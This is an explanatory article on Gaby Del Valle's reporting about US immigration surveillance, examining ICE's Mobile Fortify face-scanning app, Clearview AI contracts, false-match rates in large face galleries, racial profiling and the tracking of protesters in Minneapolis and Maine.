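# Gaby Del Valle's reporting on facial recognition in US immigration enforcement

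## Del Valle's reporting on immigration surveillance

Gaby Del Valle is a policy reporter at The Verge, a US technology news site. She covers privacy, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the "tech-right", according to her Verge author page, *Gaby Del Valle*. She writes about how the government finds, tracks and deports immigrants, and about the companies that sell it the tools to do so. Those tools now include facial recognition, software that identifies people from images of their faces, though much of what the public knows about its use came from reporters at other outlets. Joseph Cox of 404 Media, a worker-owned news site, covered the face-scanning app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use. "They point their cameras at someone's face," Cox told the Columbia Journalism Review in *Look Who’s Tracking* (2026). Del Valle has written mostly about the larger system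 that the app belongs to.

Del Valle came to surveillance through her reporting on immigration. The Nation's author page, *Gaby Del Valle*, lists articles going back to 2018, the earliest on xenophobia in the conservation movement. In 2022 the radio station KPFA introduced her in *DHS surveilling US citizens w/ Gaby Del Valle* as a freelance immigration reporter who had helped found BORDER/LINES, a weekly newsletter on immigration policy. Her first book, *Blood and Soil*, is due from Bloomsbury in 2027. Political Research Associates' profile, *Gaby Del Valle*, describes it as a history of early conservationists' entanglements with eugenics and nativism. This background shows in her surveillance reporting, where she tends to ask whom the state wants to keep out before she asks what a given technology can do.

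### The agencies and the early articles

Congress created DHS in 2002 in response to the September 11 attacks. The new department took over immigration enforcement from the Immigration and Naturalization Service, part of the Justice Department, and split the work between Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and ICE. CBP, which includes the Border Patrol, polices the borders and ports of entry. ICE arrests, detains and deports people inside the country. Its criminal investigations division, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), usually investigates crimes such as drug trafficking and child exploitation.

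In her September 2022 article for The Nation, *DHS Surveillance Increasingly Targets US Citizens*, Del Valle argued that merging immigration agencies into the same department as counterterrorism associated immigrants with suspected terrorists and gave border agents access to equipment from overseas wars. By 2007, CBP was flying Predator drones along the Mexican border. One of her most direct examples of border equipment being used over American cities is from 2020, when DHS sent helicopters, planes and drones to watch racial justice protests in more than 15 cities. One of the aircraft was a Predator from the border fleet.

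The same article opens with officers of the Federal Protective Service, the DHS agency that guards federal buildings, knocking on a Texas woman's door days after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, over a violent tweet about the ruling. Del Valle argued that most Americans, if they think of DHS at all, associate it with airport screening or with policing other people's immigration status, but that the department can watch them too.

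Two passages Del Valle wrote in 2022 bear on facial recognition without naming it. She wrote that CBP scans the biometric information of everyone who enters on foot through a port of entry, and that under a program called Secure Communities, the biometrics of every person booked into a local jail go into a database that ICE can search. She did not specify which biometrics she meant, and the term covers fingerprints and irises as well as faces. She also wrote that, contrary to popular belief, ICE did not walk up to random people in the street and ask for papers. Agents picked a target, monitored that person, often through social media, and made the arrest at a home, workplace or courthouse. By May 2026 she was writing about street arrests of people whom agents had come across while looking for someone else. The change is relevant to facial recognition because an agent who has just stopped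 a stranger has more need of an app to identify the person than an agent who has followed a known target for a week.

Her best-known work from that period is "The most surveilled place in America", a Verge report on border technology in the Arizona borderlands. Wallace House's *Announcing the 2023 Livingston Award Finalists* (2023) lists her as a national reporting finalist for the article. In November 2021, while she was reporting on border technology for The Verge, CBP gave her a tour of its equipment around Tucson. In *Surveillance has a body count* (March 2024), Del Valle recalled watching CBP follow a group of 11 migrants with a Predator drone and seeing the remote camera feeds that agents monitor from an air-conditioned office. Later, she was walking in Organ Pipe Cactus National Monument with a local activist when a Border Patrol agent drove up and told them he had seen them on one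 of the cameras.

CBP counted at least 895 deaths at the border in fiscal year 2022, up 57 percent from the year before, and blamed heat, terrain and smugglers. In her 2024 article, Del Valle argued that the real cause was "the vast surveillance apparatus", because it pushes people onto remote routes where agents are less likely to catch them and they are far more likely to die. Decent evidence supports her argument. The Border Patrol's 1994 plan described forcing crossers onto "more hostile terrain", and a 2019 University of Arizona study found a significant correlation between the placement of surveillance technology, migrants' routes and the places where people recovered remains. But the correlation doesn't show how many of the 895 deaths surveillance caused. Del Valle herself lists two other causes, record heat and the pandemic-era expulsion policy called Title 42, which led some people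 to attempt the crossing repeatedly. She also notes that 131 of the 895 were partial skeletal remains, so those people could have died in earlier years.

### "The border is everywhere"

Del Valle's fullest statement of her argument is *The border is everywhere* (2026), her May 2026 report from the Border Security Expo, a trade show held at the Phoenix Convention Center on May 5 and 6. Immigration officials mingle there with companies bidding for border contracts, according to MacDonald-Evoy (2026) in *Border Security Expo returns to Phoenix with Trump officials and military-grade tech*. Del Valle counted 193 vendors and found the mood close to triumphant. *The most ghoulish things we saw at the Phoenix Border Security Expo* (2026), Phoenix New Times' account of the same two days, describes a similar mood, with officials and executives congratulating themselves on closing the southern border.

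Agents made 8,268 apprehensions at the southwest border in March 2026, down from 137,473 two years earlier. "We own the border now," said Rodney Scott, the CBP commissioner. John Morris, head of the Border Patrol's Tucson sector, told the audience that "we're dang close to pretty much knowing everything that comes across". Del Valle attributes the drop to policy rather than equipment. Most people who crossed under President Biden turned themselves in immediately because they wanted asylum and could only request it on US soil. Crossings fell after President Trump effectively ended asylum at the border, a move that a federal appeals court has since ruled illegal.

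This raised the question of why anyone would need more of the vendors' cameras if the border was shut. Scott said attention had moved to the interior. When agents arrest and question someone at the border, he said, they can pass what they learn to ICE "within minutes". Migrants often have relatives or friends already living in the country, so a single arrest can lead to "follow-up arrests in houses way away from the southwest border". The vendors were not worried. One said, "Welcome to government contracting," and another told Del Valle there would always be a need.

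The exhibits were mostly hardware, including surveillance towers from Anduril and its competitors, drones and devices for stopping drones, oversized trucks, riot gear for horses, and a large orange buoy from the floating barrier in the Rio Grande. VirTra, which has received more than $34 million from DHS since 2014, brought a shooting simulator whose scenarios included a protest. Officers from local police departments and sheriff's offices also attended. Many such agencies have recently signed 287(g) agreements, under which ICE authorizes local police to carry out some immigration enforcement.

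Del Valle focused on the nearly empty booth of Babel Street, a company that sells data-analysis software. Its staff would describe the product to her only as "software" and "analytics". She learned more from an internal CBP document obtained by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group. According to the document, the company's Babel X platform searches more than 52 social media platforms and millions of web addresses, takes a query in English and returns results from over 200 languages, and maps networks of people from their links on social media. An agent with a border crosser's phone number or Instagram handle can use it to look for that person's family and friends. Scott's follow-up arrests would require this kind of tool, although Scott did not name the product and Del Valle does not trace any particular arrest to it.

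A second Babel Street product tracks location. Del Valle explains that the company pays app developers to include code in their apps that sends data back to Babel Street, which shares it with customers. The American Civil Liberties Union found in 2022 that DHS was buying such data from Babel Street and other brokers, which let it get around the usual warrant process. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, CBP began awarding the company contracts in 2015. Federal spending records show that DHS contracts with the company have totaled more than $21 million since then. Babel Street did not respond to The Verge's request for comment.

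The claim that border tools move inland seems strongest as a claim about data and institutions. CBP gathers leads under the looser rules that apply at the border, and ICE uses them in places where people have homes and jobs. The towers and buoys in Phoenix were still border equipment, while Scott described information traveling inland, along with the habit of acting on it quickly. Babel X fits that description well because the software works the same in Ohio as in Arizona, but for the same reason it was never tied to the border the way a watchtower is.

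Del Valle also sees a "slim but growing possibility" that the administration will use these tools on citizens. Her evidence is a speech at the expo by Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, who said the administration would soon exceed the Biden administration's four-year total of denaturalization filings, which are court cases to strip naturalized Americans of citizenship. The speech shows that the administration wants to bring such cases, but it doesn't connect any of them to Babel Street, so her cautious wording is appropriate.

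The article does not mention face recognition. The closest it comes is a scene at the booth of a company called StrongWatch, where Del Valle used a gaming controller to steer a camera mounted on a pickup truck and zoomed in on attendees' faces. The thermal view showed her that one man's nose and ears were cold, but nothing in the scene told her his name, which face recognition could have supplied.

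### Method, and where face recognition appears

Del Valle goes to events and interviews people there, but she takes many of her facts from documents and other newsrooms, which she names and links. She regularly uses court records. In June 2026 she drew on a federal complaint to report on Janette Zahia Corcelius, a Minnesota labor organizer whose phone CBP seized at the Minneapolis airport when she returned from Europe. Agents from both CBP and HSI searched her belongings, which suggests how the agencies' work overlaps. Del Valle also uses advocacy groups' press calls. In *A warrantless wiretap law is about to expire*, Del Valle (2026) relied on one for the view that "going dark" was a misleading phrase for a lapse in Section 702, the law that permits warrantless surveillance of foreigners' communications. In the same article she reported that reformers want to stop intelligence agencies from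 buying Americans' data from brokers, a practice similar to one she had described at DHS a month earlier.

Del Valle is open about her opinions. She calls immigration raids brutal, and she ended the 2024 article by predicting that the "body count" of surveillance would keep growing. Many of the outside sources she quotes belong to groups that oppose the administration's policies, but she also quotes officials, and some of her most useful material comes from Scott and Blanche. Readers who disagree with her conclusions can usually still check the complaint, spending figure or other outlet's story she relies on, though her inferences about motive call for more caution.

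None of the ten articles Del Valle published in The Verge between May 13 and June 11, 2026 mentions facial recognition. Biometrics come up once, in the Corcelius article, as a way for agents to unlock a seized phone. Judging by the headlines on The Verge's author page, her earlier pieces there from Trump's second term covered doxxing, the data company Palantir and the protests in Minneapolis. One short post was about a bill to stop immigration officers from covering their faces during arrests. DHS claims that agents must hide their identities to avoid doxxing, so officers may be masked when they stop people whose faces are visible.

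### How a face search works

To search for a face, software first finds it in the image, then straightens and scales it so that the eyes fall in a standard position. A neural network converts the result into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called a template. No single number stands for the nose or the jaw. Developers train the network on many photographs of known people, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce templates that are close together and pictures of different people produce templates that are far apart. To compare two faces, the software calculates how close their templates are and reports a similarity score.

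A one-to-one comparison checks a face against a single claimed identity, as when a border officer's system compares a traveler with their passport photograph. A one-to-many search starts without a claimed identity. The software compares the new template with every template in a gallery, the stored set of face images, and returns the records that score above a chosen threshold. A gallery might hold visa and border photographs from government files, or pictures that a company such as Clearview AI has collected from the public internet.

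A false match links a face to another person's record. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer, but the software then misses more true ones, for instance when the new photograph is blurred or the stored one is old. False matches also become more likely as the gallery grows. If each comparison of two different people has a probability *f* of producing a false match, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match for a person who is not in a gallery of *N* faces is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. If *f* were one in a million, that chance would be about 1 percent with 10,000 faces and about 63 percent with a million. Real comparisons are not fully independent, and operators can raise the threshold as a gallery grows, but a rate that seems negligible at a passport desk can still be a serious problem in a search of millions of faces.

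ICE and CBP agents use ICE's app, Mobile Fortify, to scan faces and fingerprints and search government files. Cox told CJR that agents use it "to verify someone's citizenship", but comparing faces cannot do that by itself. The software can connect a face to a record, and the agent then reads the person's status from that record. A citizen can therefore be harmed if the software picks the wrong person's record or if the right record is out of date.

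## How agents scan a face in the street and how matches go wrong

Mobile Fortify became public in June 2025, when Cox reported on leaked ICE emails. One email told deportation officers to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's timeline of the disclosures, *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. The app captures both faces and "contactless fingerprints", according to the emails in 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*. Mother Jones (2026) found in an inventory of AI systems, released by DHS in January 2026, that agents had been using the app in the field since May 2025 and that its face recognition comes from NEC, a Japanese company.

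### From the stop to the record

The clearest account of the procedure is in the app's Privacy Threshold Analysis, a short document DHS uses to decide whether a tool needs a fuller privacy review. 404 Media obtained it through a freedom of information request, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarizes it. An agent who encounters a person of interest, or an associate of that person, first photographs their face. The app sends the picture to CBP's Traveler Verification Service. If nothing matches, the agent can photograph the person's fingers, and the app searches for the prints in IDENT, the largest biometric database in the US government.

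CBP built the Traveler Verification Service for airports and border crossings, so Mobile Fortify is a more literal case of a border tool moving inland than anything Del Valle described at the Phoenix expo. At a departure gate, the service can compare a passenger with a small gallery drawn from the flight's passenger list. An agent who stops a stranger in a parking lot has no such list, so the search has to cover a far larger gallery.

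When the software finds a match, the agent sees a name, date of birth, nationality and "alien" number (which immigration agencies assign to noncitizens), and whether an immigration judge has ordered the person's removal. These details come from user manuals that Cox described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. The records belong to the State Department, CBP, the FBI and the states, and ICE may add commercial databases later. The agent then decides whether to make an arrest, keep asking questions or let the person go.

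The figure of 200 million images in that headline comes from the manuals and dates from mid-2025. In June, Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that a version for local police would search "hundreds of millions of images". A day later, Raw Story (2026) gave a figure of 250 million for the same version in *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition*. The gallery may have grown since mid-2025, or the two versions may search different files.

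Estimates of how often agents use the app vary less. Mother Jones, citing court filings, reported more than 100,000 uses by the time DHS disclosed the app in January 2026. In February, WIRED reported 100,000 uses and attributed them to ICE. If agents had used the app at a steady pace since May, they would have made roughly 400 scans a day. The number of people scanned is probably lower than the number of scans, since agents sometimes scan the same person twice.

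ICE "does not provide the opportunity for individuals to decline or consent" to being scanned, according to the privacy document, and agents may scan anyone regardless of citizenship. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told 404 Media that a person asked for papers can stay silent and face the consequences, but face recognition leaves fewer options. In a video from Minneapolis, agents asked a woman named Omar for ID, and she answered that she was a US citizen and didn't need to carry any. One of them then appeared to photograph her without asking, Common Dreams reported. In another Minneapolis stop, agents boxed in Luis Martinez's SUV while he was on his way to work and held a phone inches from his face, according to PBS's *Department of Homeland Security intensifies surveillance in immigration raids, sweeping in citizens* (2026).

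DHS keeps the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years, even if a photograph matched nothing. The rule covers US citizens too, according to filings that Mother Jones quoted from a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago. In 2023, a senior CBP official at John F. Kennedy airport told the same journalist that CBP did not store citizens' data for more than 12 hours. He was talking about travelers at the airport, so DHS hasn't necessarily broken a promise, but it now keeps a citizen's photograph far longer if an agent takes it on a sidewalk.

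### What a very large gallery does to the error rate

If someone's picture is not in Mobile Fortify's gallery, the chance that a search produces at least one false match can be estimated as 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, where *N* is the number of images, *f* is the false-match rate per comparison, and the comparisons are assumed to be independent. With 200 million images and a false-match rate of one in a billion, the chance is about 18 percent. With a rate of one in a million, the search would produce about 200 false matches on average, and a search with none would be practically impossible. At that rate, the chance for a gallery of 300 airline passengers is about 0.03 percent.

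Both values of *f* are illustrations, because DHS has not disclosed the app's error rate, which depends on the threshold the agency chose. Under the formula, *f* would have to fall to about one in 20 billion to bring the chance of a false match down to 1 percent with 200 million images.

The independence assumption is also rough. A gallery of 200 million images may contain several pictures of the same person, and a stranger who resembles one picture will probably resemble the others. Patrick Grother, who tests face recognition at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same formula in his June 2026 talk (Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*) but adds that some algorithms don't follow it, because their false-positive rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. If NEC's software works that way, the 18 percent figure could be much too high.

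The risk of a false match is also higher for people whose photographs are not in the gallery, because a person who is in it will usually match their own photograph best. Mother Jones lists passport records, visa files and border entry photos among the app's sources. The people most likely to be missing from those files are citizens who have never had a passport and immigrants who crossed the border without meeting an officer. An agent would want to treat these two groups very differently, and a false match could lead to the wrong decision about either.

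The technology can still perform well. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and used ten algorithms to search it for matches to other photographs of him. They ranked him first with a high score for several of these, including one with his head turned 90 degrees. Accuracy is also still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a competitor of NEC, announced in August that its errors in NIST's test of visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40 percent since its 2025 submission. But NIST's largest search test has a gallery of 12 million identities. Mobile Fortify has 200 million images, about 17 times as many, though images and identities are not directly comparable. Even an excellent NIST result would therefore not show how well the app performs at its own scale.

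The quality of street photographs is another problem. Grother says the accuracy of face search depends on having a recent leading algorithm, a picture of the person in the database that is not too old, and a new photograph of decent quality. Agents control only the new photograph, and not very well if the person is turning away or sitting in a car. He showed that both misses and false matches become more common as a face turns from the camera, and that very low-resolution images can get high match scores with photographs of strangers.

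Error rates also differ between groups of people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches occur mainly because faces are anatomically similar, even in pristine photographs, and that a group's rate can be higher when developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from that group. Grother reported that, at a fixed threshold, a 2023 algorithm by the company Innovatrics falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons, Kenyan women aged 20 or under about once in 200, and Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72. In a one-to-many test of another algorithm, the false-positive rate was 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. The gaps vary a lot between algorithms, and these are some of the larger ones. These figures don't show NEC's rates, and a search of 200 million images would need a much stricter threshold than the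 one in the Innovatrics test.

False matches depend as much on who is in the gallery as on the algorithm. Grother gives the example of a gallery with 20,000 people from a group with a high false-match rate (one in 100,000) and 80,000 from a group with a low one (one in 10 million), assuming that nobody falsely matches across groups. If officers search for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom are in the gallery, they can expect about 200 false positives from the smaller group and 8 from the larger. A gallery full of visa and border photographs, searched mostly for people whom agents take to be foreign, could produce a similar imbalance. NIST warns that demographic effects grow when the affected group is both in the gallery and among the people searched for.

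An agent who compares the two faces may not catch a false match. According to Grother, software is far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the person is tired, untrained, short of time or looking at faces from an unfamiliar group. Several of those conditions are likely in a street stop.

### Wrong names and the "definitive" claim

The best-documented error happened in Oregon in 2025. During an immigration raid, authorities scanned a woman they had detained, and Mobile Fortify returned two different names, both wrong. Because the names differed, anyone could have told that at least one was wrong without knowing her real name. 404 Media reported the error in *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, based on a CBP official's testimony. The testimony is strong evidence because the official had no obvious reason to make the app look worse than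 it was.

The case of Abdikafi Abdurahman Abdullahi, a Somali American who became a US citizen in 2016, is less certain. He was waiting for an Uber fare at the Minneapolis airport on January 7, 2026, when about a dozen ICE agents knocked on his car door and demanded proof of citizenship. He refused to show ID and started filming. An agent commented that their accents were different, and an officer scanned his face. According to Abdullahi, the app brought up a profile for someone named "Ali". The officers tried again, failed to identify him and walked away.

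His video shows the scan, but only his own account supports the claim that it returned the wrong name, and DHS declined to answer Mother Jones' questions about it. Naturalized citizens like him have given the government photographs, so his picture may have been in the gallery. If he is right about the name, the software may have missed his record and matched him to another man's.

A handful of known mistakes among 100,000 uses is not enough to calculate an error rate. The true number of mistakes could be fairly low, but it could also be much higher than the known count, because people rarely see the name on an agent's screen, and the Oregon case came out only through testimony. DHS is in the best position to find out, by comparing a sample of results with fingerprints or documents.

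ICE has reportedly told lawmakers that the app provides a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate. 404 Media contrasted that claim with the Oregon testimony. DHS was more careful, telling Mother Jones that the tool helps "support accurate identity and immigration-status verification". WIRED disputed even that, reporting in February 2026 that the app cannot reliably verify who people are. A one-to-many search can only give an agent a lead to check, and the Oregon woman's two names show what can happen if nobody checks it.

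ICE's position on birth certificates has some merit, because they have no photograph and an agent can't tell whether the person holding one is the person it describes. But that argument fails for documents with a picture. Nathan Freed Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told Democracy Now! about a client, a US citizen, who kept asking agents in Minnesota to look at his passport card. Wessler said they refused, drove him to a facility, insisted on scanning his face, and let him go only after the scan, when he finally convinced them to look at the card. Comparing him with the photograph on the card would have been an easier, one-to-one check that took seconds.

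EFF cites a reported case in which ICE wrongly concluded that a US citizen "could be deported based on biometric confirmation of his identity". A false match could cause such an error, but so could a correct match to a file from before the person became a citizen, so even a correct match isn't definitive.

### Is profiling more effective than the technology?

Del Valle did not report any of these cases. Her closest article on the subject is *Trump's mass deportations are only possible with racial profiling*, published on May 29, 2026. In it, Del Valle (2026) argued that ICE's surveillance equipment "is apparently far less effective than racial profiling". She does not mention Mobile Fortify, and her evidence comes from The City, a nonprofit newsroom in New York. The City reviewed court records of more than 1,200 arrests in the New York area between October 2025 and mid-March 2026 and found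 that 430 were street arrests. Latinos made up 93 percent of those arrested on the street but 66 percent of the area's undocumented population.

If everyone in the street arrests was undocumented, an undocumented Latino was nearly seven times as likely as an undocumented non-Latino to be among them. Some of the gap could have other causes. Latinos may do more of the work that puts people on the street early in the morning. The records are also habeas petitions, in which detainees ask a judge to release them, so they leave out anyone who never filed one. But these differences would have to be very large to explain a factor of seven.

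In one example reported by The City, agents circled a Staten Island block one February afternoon looking for Julio, a 25-year-old Mexican man. They detained Isaias, a 36-year-old Guatemalan, and then Juan, a 21-year-old Guatemalan, and described each as "a male who was believed to be the intended target". Then they arrested Alejandro, who was 47, because he had left the building they were watching. Isaias and Juan have since left the country.

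These arrests are good evidence that agents act on slight resemblances, but they show little about technology, because Del Valle doesn't report whether the agents scanned any of the three men or how they chose the building. A surveillance tool may well have led them to it. A working face scan might have shown them that Isaias was not Julio. But The City also found cases in which agents kept holding people after it was clear they had the wrong person, so better information might not have changed the outcome.

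The comparison also depends on what "effective" means. Del Valle probably means making many arrests, and by that measure profiling worked three times in an afternoon, though it failed each time to find Julio. To show that the equipment does worse, she would need to know how many arrests began with a lead from a database, a phone's location or a face match, and The City's figures don't separate those out.

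An agent uses appearance to decide whom to stop, and Mobile Fortify to find out who that person is. Del Valle's argument would be stronger if it said that profiling and face scanning work together. The ACLU makes a similar claim in *Hussen v. Noem*, a class action alleging that agents stop people and scan their faces because of perceived race and ethnicity. Selective stops can also make the software's errors more common. In Grother's example, 1,000 searches from each of two groups produced about 208 false positives in total. If officers instead searched for 1,800 people from the group with the high false-match rate and 200 from the other, they could expect about 362 with the same software and gallery.

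In *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*, on September 8, 2025, the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to suspend a Los Angeles judge's temporary order while the government appealed. The order had barred agents there from making stops based solely on apparent race or ethnicity, language or accent, type of location, or type of work, alone or in combination. The majority gave no reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, said that ethnicity alone cannot justify a stop but can be a "relevant factor" alongside others. Del Valle was therefore incorrect when she wrote that the Court "recently ruled that racial profiling is permissible" in immigration enforcement.

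Kavanaugh's view follows *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975). *Words Written on Water* (2026), a law journal essay, recounts that the Court held in that case that Border Patrol agents needed more than "Mexican ancestry" to stop a car, but could count "Mexican appearance" as one factor. The essay is as critical of the 2025 order as Del Valle is, and argues that it effectively gives agents carte blanche to profile. Later in her article, Del Valle similarly writes that the Court "effectively allowed" profiling. Her wording there is easier to defend, because the order let agents in Los Angeles resume stops on grounds the judge had barred. The order did not address whether agents may scan the faces of the people they stop.

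## Clearview AI and the identification of protesters

In the winter of 2026, Del Valle spent a week in Minneapolis during Operation Metro Surge, DHS's largest immigration operation up to that point. Federal agents had recently shot and killed two people there, Renee Good and Alex Pretti. Her February 12 article, *ICE is pushing Minneapolis underground* (2026), is mostly about immigrants who had stopped leaving their homes and the neighbors who brought them groceries and rent money.

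Much of Del Valle's reporting is first-hand. She rode with "commuters", volunteers who drive around looking for agents' unmarked cars and follow them. On her first patrol, they found one ICE agent in three hours, napping in his car. At the airport, she watched 23 shackled detainees board a charter flight. She also met a tech executive who had put up more than 20 cameras around the city to spot agents, which she described as fighting surveillance with surveillance.

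Other parts of Del Valle's reporting rest on what people told her. Beatrice Adler-Bolton, a podcast host, said a man with a rifle in his lap had photographed her from a car outside her house, and that agents came back the next day and took pictures through her windows. Several commuters said agents had threatened them with arrest. Some had followed agents' cars and ended up outside their own homes, and they suspected that the agents had looked up their license plates. Most of the people Del Valle interviewed asked her to use pseudonyms.

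Face recognition takes up only two sentences, and neither comes from Del Valle's own reporting. In the first, she wrote that DHS was "reportedly using two facial-recognition tools to track protesters and observers", but she did not name the tools. Two weeks earlier, The New York Times' *How ICE already knows who Minneapolis protesters are* (2026) had identified them as Mobile Fortify and Clearview AI. In the second, she cited court filings about a woman who lost her Global Entry privileges three days after an ICE agent photographed her. Del Valle does not appear to have written an article about Clearview.

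### From a photograph to a web page

Clearview's founders, Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz, hired engineers to write software that copies pictures of faces from websites, including news sites, school sites and social networks such as Facebook, Instagram and Venmo. An investigator uploads a photograph, and the software compares it with the collected pictures in a one-to-many search. It returns the most similar ones, with links to the pages they came from. The investigator then has to decide whether any of them shows the right person and work out a name from the page. Clearview tells police in a disclaimer that its results are not definitive and that they need to confirm an identity by other means.

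Government galleries link visa and passport photographs to records with names and dates of birth that an official has checked. Clearview's pictures come with whatever information is on the web page, which might name the couple in a wedding photograph but not the guest behind them. But Clearview can also find people who are missing from travel and immigration files, which makes it well suited to identifying protesters, many of whom are citizens.

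The gallery is also far larger. ICE's contract describes more than 50 billion images, about 250 times the 200 million in Mobile Fortify's manuals. If the false-match rate were one in a billion per comparison, a search for someone who isn't in the gallery would produce about 50 false matches on average. The rate would have to fall to about one in five trillion to reduce the chance of any false match to 1 percent. The assumption that comparisons are independent is even rougher here, because 50 billion images is about six for every person alive.

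A web page can help an investigator rule out a false match. If agents are looking for someone who was in Minneapolis that morning, they can easily dismiss a lookalike who was posting from Australia at the time. A lookalike who lives in St. Paul and has posted about immigration raids is much harder to dismiss, and the page could even make the false match more convincing.

### Contracts and stated purposes

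ICE employees had used or tested Clearview before February 2020, according to data reviewed by BuzzFeed News. People at nearly 2,000 public agencies had searched its images. Some were looking for Black Lives Matter protesters, though they did not necessarily work at ICE. Later in 2020, ICE bought Clearview licenses for $224,000. As recently as January 2025, DHS reported that ICE used the software only to investigate child sexual exploitation and abuse, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Ars Technica's *ICE observer says her Global Entry was revoked* (2026).

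The stated purpose became broader that September. 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition* reported a $3.75 million award, dated September 5, 2025, under a contract worth $9,225,000. According to the procurement record, the software would help HSI identify victims and offenders in child exploitation cases and in "assaults against law enforcement officers". Another contract document, quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *HSI*, refers to "a broad range of investigations including identifying, locating, and apprehending suspects", which could cover almost anything HSI does.

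CBP followed in February 2026 with a $225,000 agreement, first reported by WIRED, for what the agency called "tactical targeting". It gives CBP's intelligence division access to more than 60 billion images. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which quotes the stated purpose, the aim is to find travelers who threaten "national security, public safety and lawful trade and travel". The document indicates that analysts would use Clearview in their daily work, not only for particular investigations.

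None of these stated purposes mentions protesters, but the one about assaults could cover them if officials define assault loosely, and there is some reason to think they do. In July 2025, Kristi Noem, then the DHS secretary, said that violence against agents included "videotaping them where they're at when they're out on operations". An agent who took Noem's view could search for someone who had only filmed agents. 404 Media also noted that authorities had repeatedly accused people of attacking immigration officers in cases where the charges were later dropped or reduced.

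A Clearview spokesperson defended the contract to Ars Technica, saying its "central focus" was HSI's work on child exploitation and cybercrime. That may well be true, but ICE itself also listed assaults on officers as a use. The company has also described its product as "an after-the-fact research tool", which suggests why Clearview searches are hard to document. A bystander can film an agent scanning a face with Mobile Fortify, but wouldn't see an analyst upload the same face to Clearview later.

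### Evidence from Minneapolis

There is good evidence that agents scanned observers' faces in Minneapolis. The New York Times reviewed two photographs of agents in fatigues scanning protesters with phones, and identified the app as Mobile Fortify. In one video, agents told people that they were recording them with facial recognition and would add their faces to a database. Agents told at least seven US citizens something similar in January, according to the newspaper's count, which relied on activists' accounts and videos it had verified. However, an agent's remark doesn't prove that the software identified the person.

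The evidence for Clearview is weaker. Three unnamed current and former DHS officials said that ICE was using it in Minnesota and that agents there were using the technologies to track citizens who had protested. It's reasonable to conclude that ICE searched for protesters in Clearview, but Del Valle was right to write "reportedly", because the newspaper's article describes no such search and the photographs show the other tool.

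The woman in Del Valle's second sentence is Nicole Cleland, a 56-year-old director at Target who volunteers with a group that watches immigration agents. On January 10, Cleland was following a white Dodge Ram through Richfield, a suburb of Minneapolis, when it stopped and other vehicles blocked the road. In a court declaration quoted by Ars Technica, she said an agent walked up to her car, addressed her by name and told her that they had "facial recognition" and his body camera was recording. She said he warned that he would arrest her if she impeded their work again. On January 13, she received an email saying DHS had revoked her Global Entry and TSA PreCheck, which give approved travelers faster airport screening.

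Del Valle's summary differs from this account in two ways. The agent said he worked for the Border Patrol, not ICE, and the quoted passages don't mention him taking a photograph. In The Independent's *ICE observer lost TSA travel privileges after encounter with Border Patrol agent*, DHS responded to a question about the case by saying that body cameras "are not equipped with CBP's facial comparison technology". That rules out facial recognition by body camera, but the agent could have used a phone. He may also never have used facial recognition on her. Cleland was driving, so he could have found her name through her license plate and then mentioned facial recognition to frighten her.

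The link between the stop and the revocation is more convincing. Cleland had been in Global Entry since 2014 without incident. If an unrelated revocation had been equally likely on any day since then, the chance of it falling within a particular three-day period would be less than one in a thousand. People are more likely to go to court when the timing is striking, so the coincidence is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, but other observers have also reported losing their status after encounters with agents.

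A lawsuit that Cleland filed in July 2026 with the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other observers describes how it could have happened. According to EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), CBP checks Global Entry members through its Automated Targeting System, which searches many government databases, and repeats the check even when a member has no plans to travel. If an agent files damaging information about a member, CBP can find it and revoke the membership. A Maine lawsuit alleges that Mobile Fortify photographs go into the same system, along with the location of each scan. But an agent could also file a report after looking up a license plate. Jacquelyn Ivey, another plaintiff in Cleland's lawsuit, had to hand agents her driver's license before they would let her leave a parking lot in Charlotte, so they did not need face recognition to identify her.

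A CBP spokesperson told GovExec (*Suit alleges DHS targeted people observing and protesting immigration agents*, 2026) that the agency does not revoke memberships "because someone exercises their First Amendment rights", but can revoke them from people who fail to show that they are low-risk. If CBP treats an agent's claim that someone was "impeding" as a sign of risk, both statements could be true and Cleland could still have lost her status for observing agents, even though CBP recorded a different reason.

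### The "nice little database"

On January 23, Colleen Fagan, a social worker, was filming agents outside an apartment complex in the Portland, Maine, area when two of them approached with their phones out. One appeared to film her face and the other her license plate. She asked why they were taking her information. "Cause we have a nice little database," an agent replied, adding that she was now "considered a domestic terrorist". Fagan's video of the exchange went viral. NPR's Joffe-Block (2026) reported in *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* that she had joined a class action against DHS. Another plaintiff, Elinor Hilton, said agents at a Home Depot two days earlier had told her she was going on a "domestic terrorist watchlist".

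Todd Lyons, then the acting head of ICE, was asked about the video at a House hearing on February 10. "There is no database of protesters, sir," he replied (The Washington Times, 2026). He added that no database was "tracking United States citizens". The same day, Reuters quoted two ICE officials who described an internal database with protesters' names, photographs, locations and license plates.

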